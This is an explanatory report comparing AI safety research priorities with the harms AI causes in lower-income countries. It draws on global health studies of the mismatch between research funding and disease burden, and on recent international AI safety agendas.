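# AI Safety Research Priorities and the Risks Faced by Lower-Income Countries

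## What does it mean for AI safety research to neglect lower-income countries?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Its best-known branch studies whether the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, might deceive their users, help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Researchers and officials from poorer countries object that this list leaves out many of the harms their populations face. Critics of health research made a similar complaint in the 1990s about a "10/90 gap" between research funding and the world's disease burden, and medical researchers have since tried to measure that mismatch. Doing the same for AI requires first defining which countries, harms and research the complaint covers.

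Suppose a company tests a new model before release. The model refuses to help the testers with a biological weapon, and they find no signs of deception. A clinic in northern Ethiopia then uses the model to explain a treatment in Tigrinya, a language none of the tests covered. The model translates the nurse's phrase "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in the text the patient reads.

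That mistranslation is a real case from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of 40 experts from around the world. The report also describes cases in which machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. Between 7 and 9 million people speak Tigrinya, in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The spotless test record is hypothetical, because the panel did not link the error to a model that had passed weapons or deception tests. Modern language models also beat older translation systems on low-resource languages (those with little machine-readable text for training and testing) in *OpenWHO* (2025), a collection of professionally translated health texts. But a test for weapons assistance in English cannot reveal a translation error in Tigrinya.

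### Which countries count as lower-income

From here on, "lower-income countries" means those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. Every July the Bank sorts economies by gross national income (GNI) per person in the previous year, converted into dollars by a method that smooths out short swings in exchange rates. Under the thresholds in force until June 2027, reproduced in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), a country is low-income at $1,175 or less, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that. The term therefore covers three of the Bank's four classes and a very wide range of circumstances. Eritrea and Ethiopia are both in the lowest class, according to the *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026).

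India is a lower-middle-income country and China is an upper-middle-income one. China's GNI per person is $14,230, just $145 below the high-income threshold, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. Neither country changed class in July 2026. Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Togo and Viet Nam were the only countries that did, and all six moved up, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

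China and India have 43% of the people in lower-income countries, so they strongly affect any total for the group. In 2024, low- and middle-income countries had 6.72 billion people (*Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries*, 2026), out of 8.14 billion worldwide (*Population, Total for World*, 2026). China had 1.41 billion (*Population, Total for China*, 2025) and India had 1.45 billion (*Population, Total for India*, 2025). The figures come from the World Bank, via the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database.

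| Countries in the total | People, 2024 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| All low- and middle-income countries | 6.72 billion | 83% |
| All except China | 5.31 billion | 65% |
| All except China and India | 3.86 billion | 47% |

The effect is larger still for building AI. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. If China is included, lower-income countries produced at least 35 of those 107 models, just under a third. Their share falls to at most an eighth if China is excluded, and probably less, since some of the other 13 models came from rich countries. If China's income grows a little faster than the threshold, the group will lose most of its AI industry when countries are reclassified in July, even if no country's AI development has changed.

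Revised statistics can have the same effect. According to the World Bank, Togo moved up an income class in 2026 mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person. Income classes also do not match the "Global South" as diplomats use the term. Costa Rica's delegates speak as part of the Global South in AI negotiations, yet the World Bank lists the country as high-income. Languages also cross borders, so a Tigrinya speaker in a Swedish hospital can receive the same mistranslation as one in Asmara, although the Swedish hospital is more likely to have an interpreter available.

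### Counting harm in DALYs

To compare harms of different kinds, health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, whether to early death or to illness. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, use it to set research on each disease against the damage that disease does. The total for a population is its burden of disease, and it has two parts:

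DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate years of life lost by counting the years between each person's age at death and a reference age that represents a full life. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the time a person spends with a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). A death 50 years before the reference age adds 50 DALYs. Ten years with a condition whose weight is 0.2 add 10 × 0.2 = 2 DALYs, so one such death counts as much as 25 such illnesses. Global studies use the same reference lifespan everywhere, so the death of a 30-year-old counts as much in Chad as in Japan.

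A hypothetical example shows how measuring AI failures in DALYs differs from counting them. Suppose a clinic's translation tool garbles 1,000 instructions. In 990 cases, somebody notices the error or the patient recovers regardless. Nine patients stay ill for an extra month with a condition that has a disability weight of 0.2, for a total of 0.15 DALYs. One patient refuses treatment and dies 50 years early. The total burden is slightly over 50 DALYs, nearly all of it from one death, which a count of errors would not show. Two tools with the same error rate can differ a hundredfold in burden if one translates appointment reminders and the other translates doses.

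### Narrow and broad definitions of AI safety research

"AI safety research" has at least two meanings. Narrowly, it means technical work on general-purpose models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests, testing their capabilities, examining their internal workings for signs of deception, and designing controls for agents that act with little supervision. Broadly, it means any work on harm from any AI system, whoever does it. This would include an economist's study of a lender's credit-scoring software, or a lawyer's documentation of people whom an automated welfare system wrongly turned away.

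The United Nations panel distinguishes general-purpose AI, which can perform or adapt to a wide variety of tasks, from task-specific AI, which is built for one job in one domain. If a chatbot used in a clinic mistakenly produces "insecticides", work on that error falls within the narrow definition. Work on the same error by a dedicated translation program does not, though the difference would matter little to the patient.

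The definition of AI safety research affects the measured gap, because a fair comparison requires equally broad definitions of research and harm. A critic who counts only narrow safety research, but compares it with every harm that AI systems cause, will find a gap whatever researchers do. A broad definition can mislead too, because it includes years of work by development economists, health-informatics teams and human rights groups, most of whom have never called their work "safety". The measured gap could then shrink even if every institute with "AI safety" in its name kept testing exactly what it tested before.

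The narrow definition is better for studying how specialist laboratories, institutes and funders spend their effort, and the broad one is better for finding out whether anybody is studying a given harm. The narrow definition also includes some research that is relevant to lower-income countries. For example, testing whether a chatbot still refuses harmful requests in Hausa or Bengali is narrow, technical safety research, and its results matter most to people in those countries.

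### Model risk and deployment risk

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Liz Orembo, who leads international engagement at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, wrote it in July 2026, shortly after governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Model risk, in her terms, comes from what a system is capable of, such as deception, autonomous action, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. Deployment risk comes from how a system, the institution that uses it and the surrounding society interact. She gives everyday examples, such as credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, a welfare system with no route of appeal, and a medical translator used in a language it was never tested in. She argues that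 a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in a new place because the relationships around it have changed.

Part of her argument is that many safety proposals assume a country has reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and journalists, regulators or courts that can act on what a company discloses. Where those institutions are missing, a transparency report that would protect people elsewhere has little effect. This is the most useful part of the distinction because it explains how the same product with the same safeguards can be tolerable in Denmark and dangerous in Malawi.

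The two categories overlap. Orembo classifies language failures as deployment problems, but a developer can measure Tigrinya errors in a laboratory and reduce them with better training data. The harm an error causes also depends on the setting, including whether a bilingual nurse catches the mistake, which a laboratory cannot measure. The United Nations panel similarly argues that testing should cover the whole deployed system, including the tools, the environment and the users.

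Model risk and deployment risk both affect rich and poor countries. A pathogen designed with AI help would cross borders, and the panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to absorb an attack and recover. Wealthy countries also have many unfair algorithms. Orembo calls concerns about frontier models legitimate but considers the emphasis on them disproportionate.

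### Three claims inside the charge of neglect

A complaint about proportion bundles together several statements that need different evidence.

One meaning of neglect is that researchers concentrate on certain risks. This can be checked by sorting papers, grants, staff or safety tests by the risk they address and comparing the shares. Someone could accept the count and still defend the present priorities. The result will vary with how the field is defined and what is counted, since an institute may publish a broad agenda but spend most of its money on one part of it.

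Another claim is that the burden on lower-income countries comes from risks other than those the research prioritizes. Testing this claim requires estimates of harm by risk and by country, including catastrophes that have not happened, counted as their probability multiplied by the loss. Many documented mistranslations and unjust loan refusals would not be enough to prove it, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh many modest ones. If nobody collects reports in a country such as Eritrea, the absence of reports is not evidence against the claim either. The United Nations panel notes that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. According to Orembo, Costa Rica's science minister observed at the Geneva meeting that concentrated AI infrastructure leads to concentrated evidence about its risks.

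The remaining claim is that moving research would reduce harm. This depends on what one more researcher or another million dollars would achieve on the neglected problem, and on what work would go undone where they came from. Neither paper counts nor estimates of burden can establish the claim.

Researchers may well concentrate on a few risks while lower-income countries suffer mainly from others. Redirecting the research could still fail to help, because knowledge may not be what these countries lack. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel credits the benefit partly to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment afterwards. Without that network, a better algorithm would have identified cases more accurately, but the patients could still have gone blind. Similarly, someone wrongly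 removed from a welfare roll may need a tribunal more than a study.

General progress might also fix a problem before a dedicated project does, as the results in *OpenWHO* tentatively suggest for translation. But this is a weak reason to wait, because recent studies that the panel cites find that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Moving researchers away from work on catastrophic risk would also, if that work is effective, increase a danger to everyone, and more than four in five of the world's people live in lower-income countries.

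Even if research already matched burden perfectly, more of it could still be worthwhile. A set of medical test sentences in Tigrinya, for example, might cost very little and save lives. Someone who cares only about preventing harm should therefore treat a mismatch as a clue about where to look, and seek separate evidence that research there would do good. Someone who holds the fair-share principle, that each problem deserves research in proportion to the suffering it causes, could object to the mismatch as unjust even without that evidence.

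## What did global health find when it compared research with disease burden?

Medical researchers have been measuring the mismatch between research and disease burden since 1990. They broadly agree that it is large and disadvantages lower-income countries, but they disagree about how to measure it and whether research itself has helped narrow it.

### How 5 and 93 became 10 and 90

The 10/90 gap began as an argument made by campaigners. From the 1970s, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two American foundations, Rockefeller and Edna McConnell Clark, paid for research on tropical diseases that had attracted little money. The people who ran these programmes sat on one another's boards and went to the same meetings. *International-Health Research and the Emergence of Global Health* (Weisz and Tousignant, 2019) reports that by the late 1980s they were pressing for more research of every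 kind that might improve health in the Global South.

In 1990, the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group, estimated that the world spent $30 billion on health research and that only 5% of this, or $1.6 billion, went to health problems in developing countries. Those countries had 93% of the world's years of potential life lost, a measure of early death. Almost half of the $1.6 billion paid for researchers from rich countries to work in their own countries, according to the summary in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996).

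The Global Forum for Health Research, which opened in Geneva in January 1998, popularized the complaint as the "10/90 gap". *Prioritizing International Health* (Eberlee, 2001) traces it to the Commission through a 1993 World Bank report and a 1996 expert committee report. Over time, the figures became rounder and their meaning changed. In *The 10/90 disequilibrium in global health research*, de Francisco (2000), who worked at the Forum, uses the gap to mean that less than 10% of an annual $56 billion in research spending went to 90% of the world's health problems. *Progress is slow in narrowing the health research divide* (Abbasi, 2001) gives the same ratio but puts the total at $70 billion. The abstract of the Forum's *Ten / ninety (10 / 90) report on health research* for 2003–2004 instead compares spending with the diseases that afflict more than 90% of the world's population. The slogan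 is still used, although Rudan and Sridhar describe the Forum as largely discontinued.

These versions measure different things. The Commission counted early deaths by where they occurred, regardless of cause. "90% of the world's health problems" refers to how much harm diseases do, while "90% of the world's population" refers to how many people have them. Tooth decay, for example, affects far more people than tuberculosis but kills hardly any of them.

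A deeper problem is that the Commission's figures compare research on diseases specific to developing countries with all preventable deaths there, according to *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015). A fatal heart attack in Lagos therefore counts toward the 93%, but a trial of a heart drug in Boston doesn't count toward the 5%, even if doctors in Lagos later prescribe the drug. This mismatch matters because non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer caused half of all DALYs in lower-income countries by 2010, according to the same team's figures.

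Stevens (2004), in *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, used this point in a broader attack. Writing for the International Policy Network, a London think tank, he argued that rich and poor countries increasingly suffer from the same diseases, so poor countries will benefit from drugs developed for rich ones. He added that most of the remaining burden persists because of a lack of access rather than knowledge. Existing treatments could prevent 88% of childhood diarrhoea and 91% of childhood malaria, but about 30% of the world's people had no regular access to existing medicines. By his count, the truly neglected diseases (sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis) killed 378 people a day, compared with 3,079 for malaria.

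Stevens was right about the overlap in diseases, and the access problem is a serious objection to any plan that relies on research alone. But his count of neglected diseases is small because it uses a short list that leaves out malaria and tuberculosis, which later surveys of research funding include among the diseases that still need new products. Poorer countries may also lack a usable treatment for a disease they share with rich ones. For example, insulin that has to stay refrigerated is of limited help in a village without electricity. Von Philipsborn and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between diseases miss such needs, which arise within a single disease.

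### Dollars per DALY

Von Philipsborn and colleagues compared the burden of 26 diseases of poverty, including malaria, HIV/AIDS, cholera and hookworm, with the research money spent on each. Together, the 26 diseases caused 13.8% of the world's DALYs in 2010 but received 1.34% of the world's health research spending between 2008 and 2012.

Dividing a year's research spending by a year's disease burden gives the dollars spent per DALY. For all diseases, $266 billion divided by 2.49 billion DALYs is $107 per DALY. For the 26 diseases, $3.6 billion divided by about 344 million DALYs is about $10. The team calls a disease's share of burden divided by its share of spending the "neglect factor", which is about 10 for the 26 diseases as a group.

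| Disease | Share of global burden, 2010 | Research dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 100% | 107 |
| All 26 diseases | 13.8% | 10 |
| Leprosy | less than 0.01% | 1,914 |
| Dengue | 0.03% | 266 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3.27% | 16 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.98% | 12 |
| Malaria | 3.32% | 8 |
| Pneumococcal pneumonia and meningitis | 1.40% | 2 |
| Rheumatic fever | 0.41% | about 0.20 |

Research funding per DALY varied widely around the average. Leprosy received almost 10,000 times as much per DALY as rheumatic fever, a complication of throat infections that can scar the heart valves. Rheumatic fever accounted for about 10 million DALYs worldwide in 2010, but verified research spending on it was only about $2 million a year. Dengue and leprosy received more than their proportional share. "Diseases of the poor" is therefore too broad a category for identifying where money is short.

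A high figure can also result from past success. Leprosy has an effective multidrug treatment, which Weisz and Tousignant list among the early achievements of WHO's tropical disease programme. As a cure spreads, the disease burden shrinks, so even a modest research budget looks large per DALY. A funder who judged by this figure alone might cut research on a disease just as the world came close to eliminating it.

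The tenfold gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. The spending data come from G-FINDER, a survey that covers only diseases whose commercial market is too small to attract industry research, so a shortfall was likely from the start. G-FINDER also counts only spending that both donor and recipient have confirmed, while the worldwide total includes estimates. But the survey would have had to miss about nine dollars in every ten to account for the whole gap, which is hard to believe.

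It is harder to tell whether this neglect caused these diseases to persist. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of the world's disease burden from a much larger set of 81 poverty-related diseases and injuries fell from 51% to 38%, while the share from the 26 neglected ones fell only from 14.4% to 13.8%. Von Philipsborn and colleagues take this as a sign that the research gap will not disappear by itself. But the steady share combines opposite trends. In lower-income countries, the burden per person from HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis rose over those twenty years, while the burden from malaria and neglected tropical diseases fell by about a fifth. An epidemic of a new virus could have kept the share steady even if research had been generously funded.

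### Whether research moved or the burden did

Schmallenbach and colleagues tracked how the mismatch between research and disease burden changed from 1999 to 2021, using 6.7 million articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Because an article can cover several diseases, these produced 8.6 million links between articles and diseases. The team used GPT-4o, a language model, to decide which of PubMed's 5,032 disease terms matched which causes in the Global Burden of Disease database. To check the model, two cardiologists matched the cardiovascular disease terms by hand. Against their matches, the model classified 94.9% of articles correctly, compared with 67.0% for the older method, which relied on the International Classification of Diseases.

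The researchers then compared the share of articles with the share of DALYs for each of 16 broad disease categories. Over the whole period, cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of research than of disease burden, while cardiovascular diseases, maternal and newborn disorders, and respiratory infections had a smaller one. The categories that caused the greatest burden in North America, Europe and Oceania tended to have a surplus of research.

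To reduce the 16 comparisons to one number for each year, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

divergence = sum over all diseases of burden share × ln(burden share ÷ research share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero when every disease's share of research equals its share of burden, and it increases as the two distributions differ more. A disease with a large burden and very little research adds the most.

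The divergence between research and disease burden can fall sharply even if no scientist changes topic. In a world with only two diseases, the first might get 90% of the research and the second 10%, while each causes half of the burden. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51. If a vaccination campaign nearly wipes out the second disease, so that the first causes 80% of the remaining burden and the second 20%, the divergence becomes 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or 0.04, a fall of more than 90%. If the burden had stayed evenly split, researchers would have had to move from a 90/10 split to about 64/36 to achieve the same fall.

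Swapping research and burden in the formula changes the result for the opening figures from 0.51 to 0.37, so results from different studies are comparable only when both studies put the two in the same order.

Much as in the two-disease example, the divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because the disease burden shifted towards the existing distribution of research, not because research followed the burden. Schmallenbach and colleagues showed this by recalculating the divergence under two scenarios. When they held research shares at their 1999 values and let the burden change as it really had, the trend was almost identical to the observed one. When they held the burden fixed and let research change, the divergence did not fall at all.

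The team checked whether this result might be misleading. To test whether research responds late, they compared each year's burden with the research published ten years afterwards, and found no sign of a delayed response. Basic, applied and clinical research all showed the same pattern. Late-stage drug trials sponsored by industry matched the burden less closely than other research did, and the gap shrank more slowly.

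Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025), a summary from one co-author's university, calls the improvement "mostly accidental", which slightly overstates the case. The burden of communicable disease fell largely because of public health programmes, many of which used vaccines and drugs that came from earlier research. The two runs show that scientists did not redistribute their effort, but they do not rule out that research helped reduce the burden. In AI safety, a narrowing gap between research and harms would be weak evidence of better priorities, because the gap would narrow without any change in research if harms happened to shift towards the dangers that safety laboratories already study.

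The total also combines two opposite trends. A fall in communicable disease, concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and South Asia, reduced the 1999 divergence by about 75 percentage points, while the worldwide growth of non-communicable disease added back about 25 points. In Central and South Asia, the burden of cardiovascular disease grew much faster than the region's research on it. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region to increase its relative research effort on the infections, newborn and maternal disorders, and nutritional deficiencies that caused more than half of its burden.

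COVID-19 was the great exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes it, rose from about 8% of global DALYs in 2019 to 16% in 2021. The category's share of disease research rose from 3% to between 12% and 14%, so research that had been less than half of what the disease burden warranted almost caught up within two years. The usual explanations for why research is so slow to move don't easily account for this. They are that scientists spend years acquiring skills that suit only their own field, and that they dislike changing topic. There is good evidence for the second from the US National Institutes of Health, where *The Elasticity of Science* found that it takes a substantial amount of money to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different subject. The pandemic suggests that enough money and alarm can overcome both obstacles, at least for a disease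 that threatens rich countries too.

Without another shock of that kind, Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the gap to widen again, because communicable disease has less room left to fall. In their simulations, the divergence rises from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050 if current trends continue. The United States was withdrawing money from global health programmes when they wrote in 2025, so they also simulated an end to US public funding for research led from other countries. If the money stopped over five years, the divergence would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. Twenty years without it would undo almost half of the improvement of the previous two decades. Sub-Saharan Africa is the most exposed region, since US public money supported 20% of all the papers its researchers led and 41% of those on HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections.

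This forecast removes every paper with a foreign first author who acknowledged US public funding. That may overstate the effect, since some of the research would probably survive because other funders could step in or the US grant covered only part of the cost. The forecast may also understate the effect, because both simulations use the same forecast of disease and so leave out any additional illness that cuts to treatment programmes might cause. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its exact size.

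### How research can grow more responsive without global shares changing

A month after that study appeared, Garg and Fetzer (2025) reported a seemingly opposite finding, that medical research had become twice as responsive to domestic disease burden since 1990. Later versions of the paper list Hongyu Zhou, who has a University of Cambridge affiliation, as first author.

The supplement to Zhou, Garg and Fetzer's *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* defines responsiveness as an elasticity, the percentage difference in a country's research output associated with a 1% difference in its disease burden. If the elasticity were 0.2, a country with a 10% higher burden from some disease would publish about 2% more papers on it. Doubling the elasticity would raise that to 4%, which is still far from proportional.

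The calculation also adjusts for each country's general level of output, for the year and, most importantly, for how much research each disease attracts overall. If every country published only a third as much on newborn disorders as the burden of those disorders would suggest, the adjustment for disease would absorb the shortfall and the elasticity would not change. The global divergence, however, is made up of shortfalls of this kind.

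An example shows how both findings can be true. Two countries publish 100 papers each, 20 on malaria and 80 on heart disease. Malaria causes three quarters of the burden in one country and a quarter in the other. Heart disease causes the rest, so each disease causes half of the combined burden. Later, the country with more malaria publishes 30 papers on malaria and 70 on heart disease, while the other publishes 10 and 90. Each is now more responsive to its own population. But together they still publish 40 papers on malaria and 160 on heart disease, so the global divergence stays at 0.22.

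The studies also covered different papers. Zhou and colleagues began with 524 journals of general medicine, experimental medicine and pharmacology, so specialist journals on cancer or the heart were excluded. They kept only English-language papers whose title or abstract appeared to mention a place or an organisation, which left 308,135. A survey of anaemia in Bihar is likely to pass that filter, while a laboratory study of a protein may well not. Studies tied to a place are also the most likely to follow local needs. The sample is therefore a reasonable guide to how countries study their own populations, but a poor guide to biomedical research as a whole.

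The global shares from Schmallenbach and colleagues are the better evidence on whether the world's research matches its disease burden, and clinical trials show a similar pattern. *State of the evidence* (2021), a survey of an estimated 463,000 articles on randomised trials since 1990, found that a 10% higher burden was associated with only 5% more trials. Burden explained only about 13% of the variation in trial numbers. Enteric infections, which include cholera and typhoid, had 9,700 fewer trials than expected from their burden, and such disparities had hardly changed over time.

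Greater responsiveness has not benefited all countries equally. Zhou and colleagues found that richer countries respond more to their own disease burden, with a correlation of 0.43 between responsiveness and income per person. In lower-income countries, part of the improvement depends on outside money. The abstract of *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* reports that excluding papers with philanthropic funding reduced the estimated growth in responsiveness there by nearly 40%. *Geography of Medical Knowledge*, by Zhou, Garg and Fetzer, reports that Africa supplies many of the settings for studies of malaria and neglected tropical diseases but far fewer of the authors.

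The same project used more than 3,000 WHO outbreak alerts to test how research changes when a threat appears suddenly. Research rose quickly after an alert, both in the affected country and elsewhere. The rise was largest for new or high-profile diseases such as COVID-19, Ebola and Zika, and smaller and briefer for malaria and diarrhoeal disease. The Ebola result shows that a disease does not have to be common in rich countries to attract scientists. New and frightening diseases attract them more readily than illnesses that kill children at a steady rate every year.

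### Why research ends up where it does

*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compared the burden of 134 diseases in 2010 with articles published between 2010 and 2014. It looked for causes of the mismatch in the countries where research happens, the interests of drug companies, and the rewards for publishing.

Geography explained more of the mismatch between research and disease burden than any other factor. High-income countries had 16% of the world's people and 10% of its disease burden but produced close to 80% of the publications, while low-income countries produced 0.6%. Since most governments fund research with their own populations in mind, the world's research mainly reflects what makes people ill in rich countries. Diseases with a heavier burden per person in rich countries, such as breast cancer and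 Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the world's DALYs but were the subject of 34% of the papers. Only 4% of papers were about diseases found almost only in lower-income countries, such as malaria, which caused 14% of DALYs.

Research in the poorest countries largely matched local needs. Almost 70% of their papers dealt with diseases that mainly affect lower-income countries, close to those diseases' share of the local burden. But they published very few papers. Low-income countries devoted 36% of their publications to the diseases found almost only in lower-income countries, yet this came to just 6% of the world's research on them. High-income countries produced 58% of that research with only 3% of their publications. A small change of priorities in rich countries can therefore outweigh a complete change in poor ones, and a low-income country can match its research perfectly to its own burden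 while barely affecting the global gap between research and disease burden.

Middle-income countries fit this explanation less well. In the upper-middle-income group, diseases that weigh more on rich countries made up 19% of the burden but 30% of the publications. The lower-middle-income group gave those diseases about three times as much attention as would be proportionate to their local burden. China produced half of the upper-middle-income group's papers and India produced 60% of the lower-middle-income group's, so these results may reflect those two countries' research systems more than the dozens of others.

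Drug companies are another possible explanation for the mismatch. Private business pays for about 60% of health research and has good reason to prefer patients who can afford treatment. An earlier study of 111 medical conditions by Evans, Shim and Ioannidis found that research worldwide rose with the size of the market for treatments but not with the global burden of disease. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues examined papers that 23 large companies had written or funded. These papers leaned towards the diseases of rich countries, but so did research as a whole, to almost the same degree, even though most of it comes from public institutions.

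Public research follows a similar pattern to industry research, so it is not correcting the imbalance that the market leaves. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suspect that industry shapes public priorities by paying for work in university laboratories and by influencing public decisions. But the similarity does not establish that industry caused the imbalance in public research. Companies and governments in rich countries serve the same ageing populations, and that alone could make their research look alike.

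The data did not support the last possible explanation for the mismatch, academic prestige. Scientists in poorer countries often complain that leading journals have little interest in local diseases, which would push ambitious researchers towards the diseases of rich countries. However, papers on diseases that mainly affect lower-income countries appeared in the top quarter of journals slightly more often than papers on the diseases of rich countries.

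Papers on diseases that burden rich countries more received 18% more citations than expected for their field and year, while those on diseases found almost only in lower-income countries received 16% fewer. The team then looked only at papers without international partners, because famous foreign co-authors could skew the results. Among these papers, work on local diseases was cited more than work on rich countries' diseases in low-income countries, but less in middle-income countries. A scientist in São Paulo or Delhi may therefore gain more recognition from studying colon cancer than from studying a disease that is a bigger problem at home.

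Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this explanation "very speculative". An obvious weakness is that formal assessments of researchers in these countries usually reward journal rank rather than citation counts, and research on the local diseases was at no disadvantage in journal rank.

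## Who sets AI safety research priorities, and what do they cover?

AI safety research comes mostly from a few countries, but no single body sets its priorities. Researchers choose their own topics, a few philanthropic funders choose which researchers to pay, and international groups of experts publish lists of the problems they consider most urgent. Lower-income countries other than China play a small part in most of this, although several of the listed dangers harm people there too.

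### Where the papers come from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to find AI safety papers in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 such papers from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Of these, 30% had authors at American organisations, 18% at European ones and 12% at Chinese ones.

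These figures are estimates. ETO defines AI safety very broadly, including most work on AI security, and its model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. It covers only papers with an English title and abstract, so it misses work published solely in Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese. It also misses research that companies don't publish.

More recent data from ETO cover 2019 to 2024. The five countries with the most papers were:

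| Country | Safety papers | Share of all safety papers | Share of the most-cited papers | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

The apparent drop in the American share from 30% to 21% in a single update is probably not a real decline. The two periods share five of their six years, yet the American count fell from about 13,500 papers (30% of 45,000) to 11,829 while the worldwide total grew to about 56,000. A change in how ETO identifies papers or records authors' affiliations is a more likely explanation, so it is safer to compare countries within one edition than across editions.

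India's output grew almost sixteenfold and nearly matched the United Kingdom's, but only about 4% of its papers are among the most cited, compared with about 14% of American and Chinese papers. Citations give some idea of whose work other researchers build on, though they don't measure how useful the research is to the public.

Japan ranked tenth with 931 papers, so every lower-income country except China and India had fewer than that, or less than 2% of the total each. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten, and India is the only South Asian one. Lower-income countries outside the top ten could still have a considerable combined output, because the top ten account for at most 57% of the papers. The rest come from other countries or from authors whose affiliation is missing. The table doesn't separate these two groups, so we can't use it to calculate a total for Africa or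 Latin America.

### What the Singapore agenda includes

Published agendas are better evidence of the field's priorities than authors' locations, which are a poor guide to what their papers cover. A researcher in Bangalore may well work on the same problems as one in Berkeley, especially if both want to publish at the same conferences.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries discussed which technical research was most urgent. The resulting agenda is a good test of the charge that research priorities neglect lower-income countries, because it was meant to reflect agreement across companies and countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions, and none of the other nine works in a lower-income country, although an official from India's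 IT ministry contributed to the agenda.

The agenda groups its most urgent research into seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and sexual image abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- loss of human control over AI

This range is wider than Orembo's category of model risk. Child abuse images and chatbots that encourage suicidal users have already caused harm.

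The agenda covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which leaves out much of what concerns her. Of her four everyday examples, credit scoring usually relies on a narrow system, while the digital identity scheme and the welfare system are mainly problems of law and policy. Only the medical translator could qualify, if it runs on a general-purpose model. The other three fall outside the agenda before anyone has compared their harm with that of a cyberattack.

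These limits make sense for a meeting of technical specialists, who have no special knowledge of welfare tribunals. But because of them, the agenda cannot show whether its seven areas matter more than the problems it excludes. The contributors also did not all agree on which of the included problems should come first.

The main mention of language is in a list of four ways to improve benchmarking, where the last item is safety benchmarks (standard tests) that work across many languages. The report also notes that anyone filtering harmful material out of training data has to deal with many languages. None of the seven lists of urgent research includes testing in more languages, and no part of the main report treats lower-income countries as a group with risks of their own.

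The authors acknowledge that they wrote in English and that the contributors came from only some parts of the world. They call research on AI's wider effects on society "greatly under-emphasized" and want it to cover the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. Generative AI can still harm these people, for example when someone makes a fake video of them.

### Overlapping authors and different remits

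Two other international documents from 2026 assess the evidence on AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the second in a series that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the United Nations panel's preliminary report, published in July. The panel's first full report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

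| Document | Who wrote it | Involvement of lower-income countries | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore agenda | Three lead writers, with a steering committee of 14 and over 100 contributors | Five committee members, all at Chinese institutions | Policy research and narrow AI |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33 writers, led by a chair | One writer, at a Beijing organisation; 11 of the 29 countries that nominated advisers | Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
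| United Nations panel | 40 panel members | 17 members, eight of them from Africa | Military uses |

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but those advisers only gave technical feedback. Members of the United Nations panel, by contrast, are responsible for the text of their own report. One of the panel's two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines.

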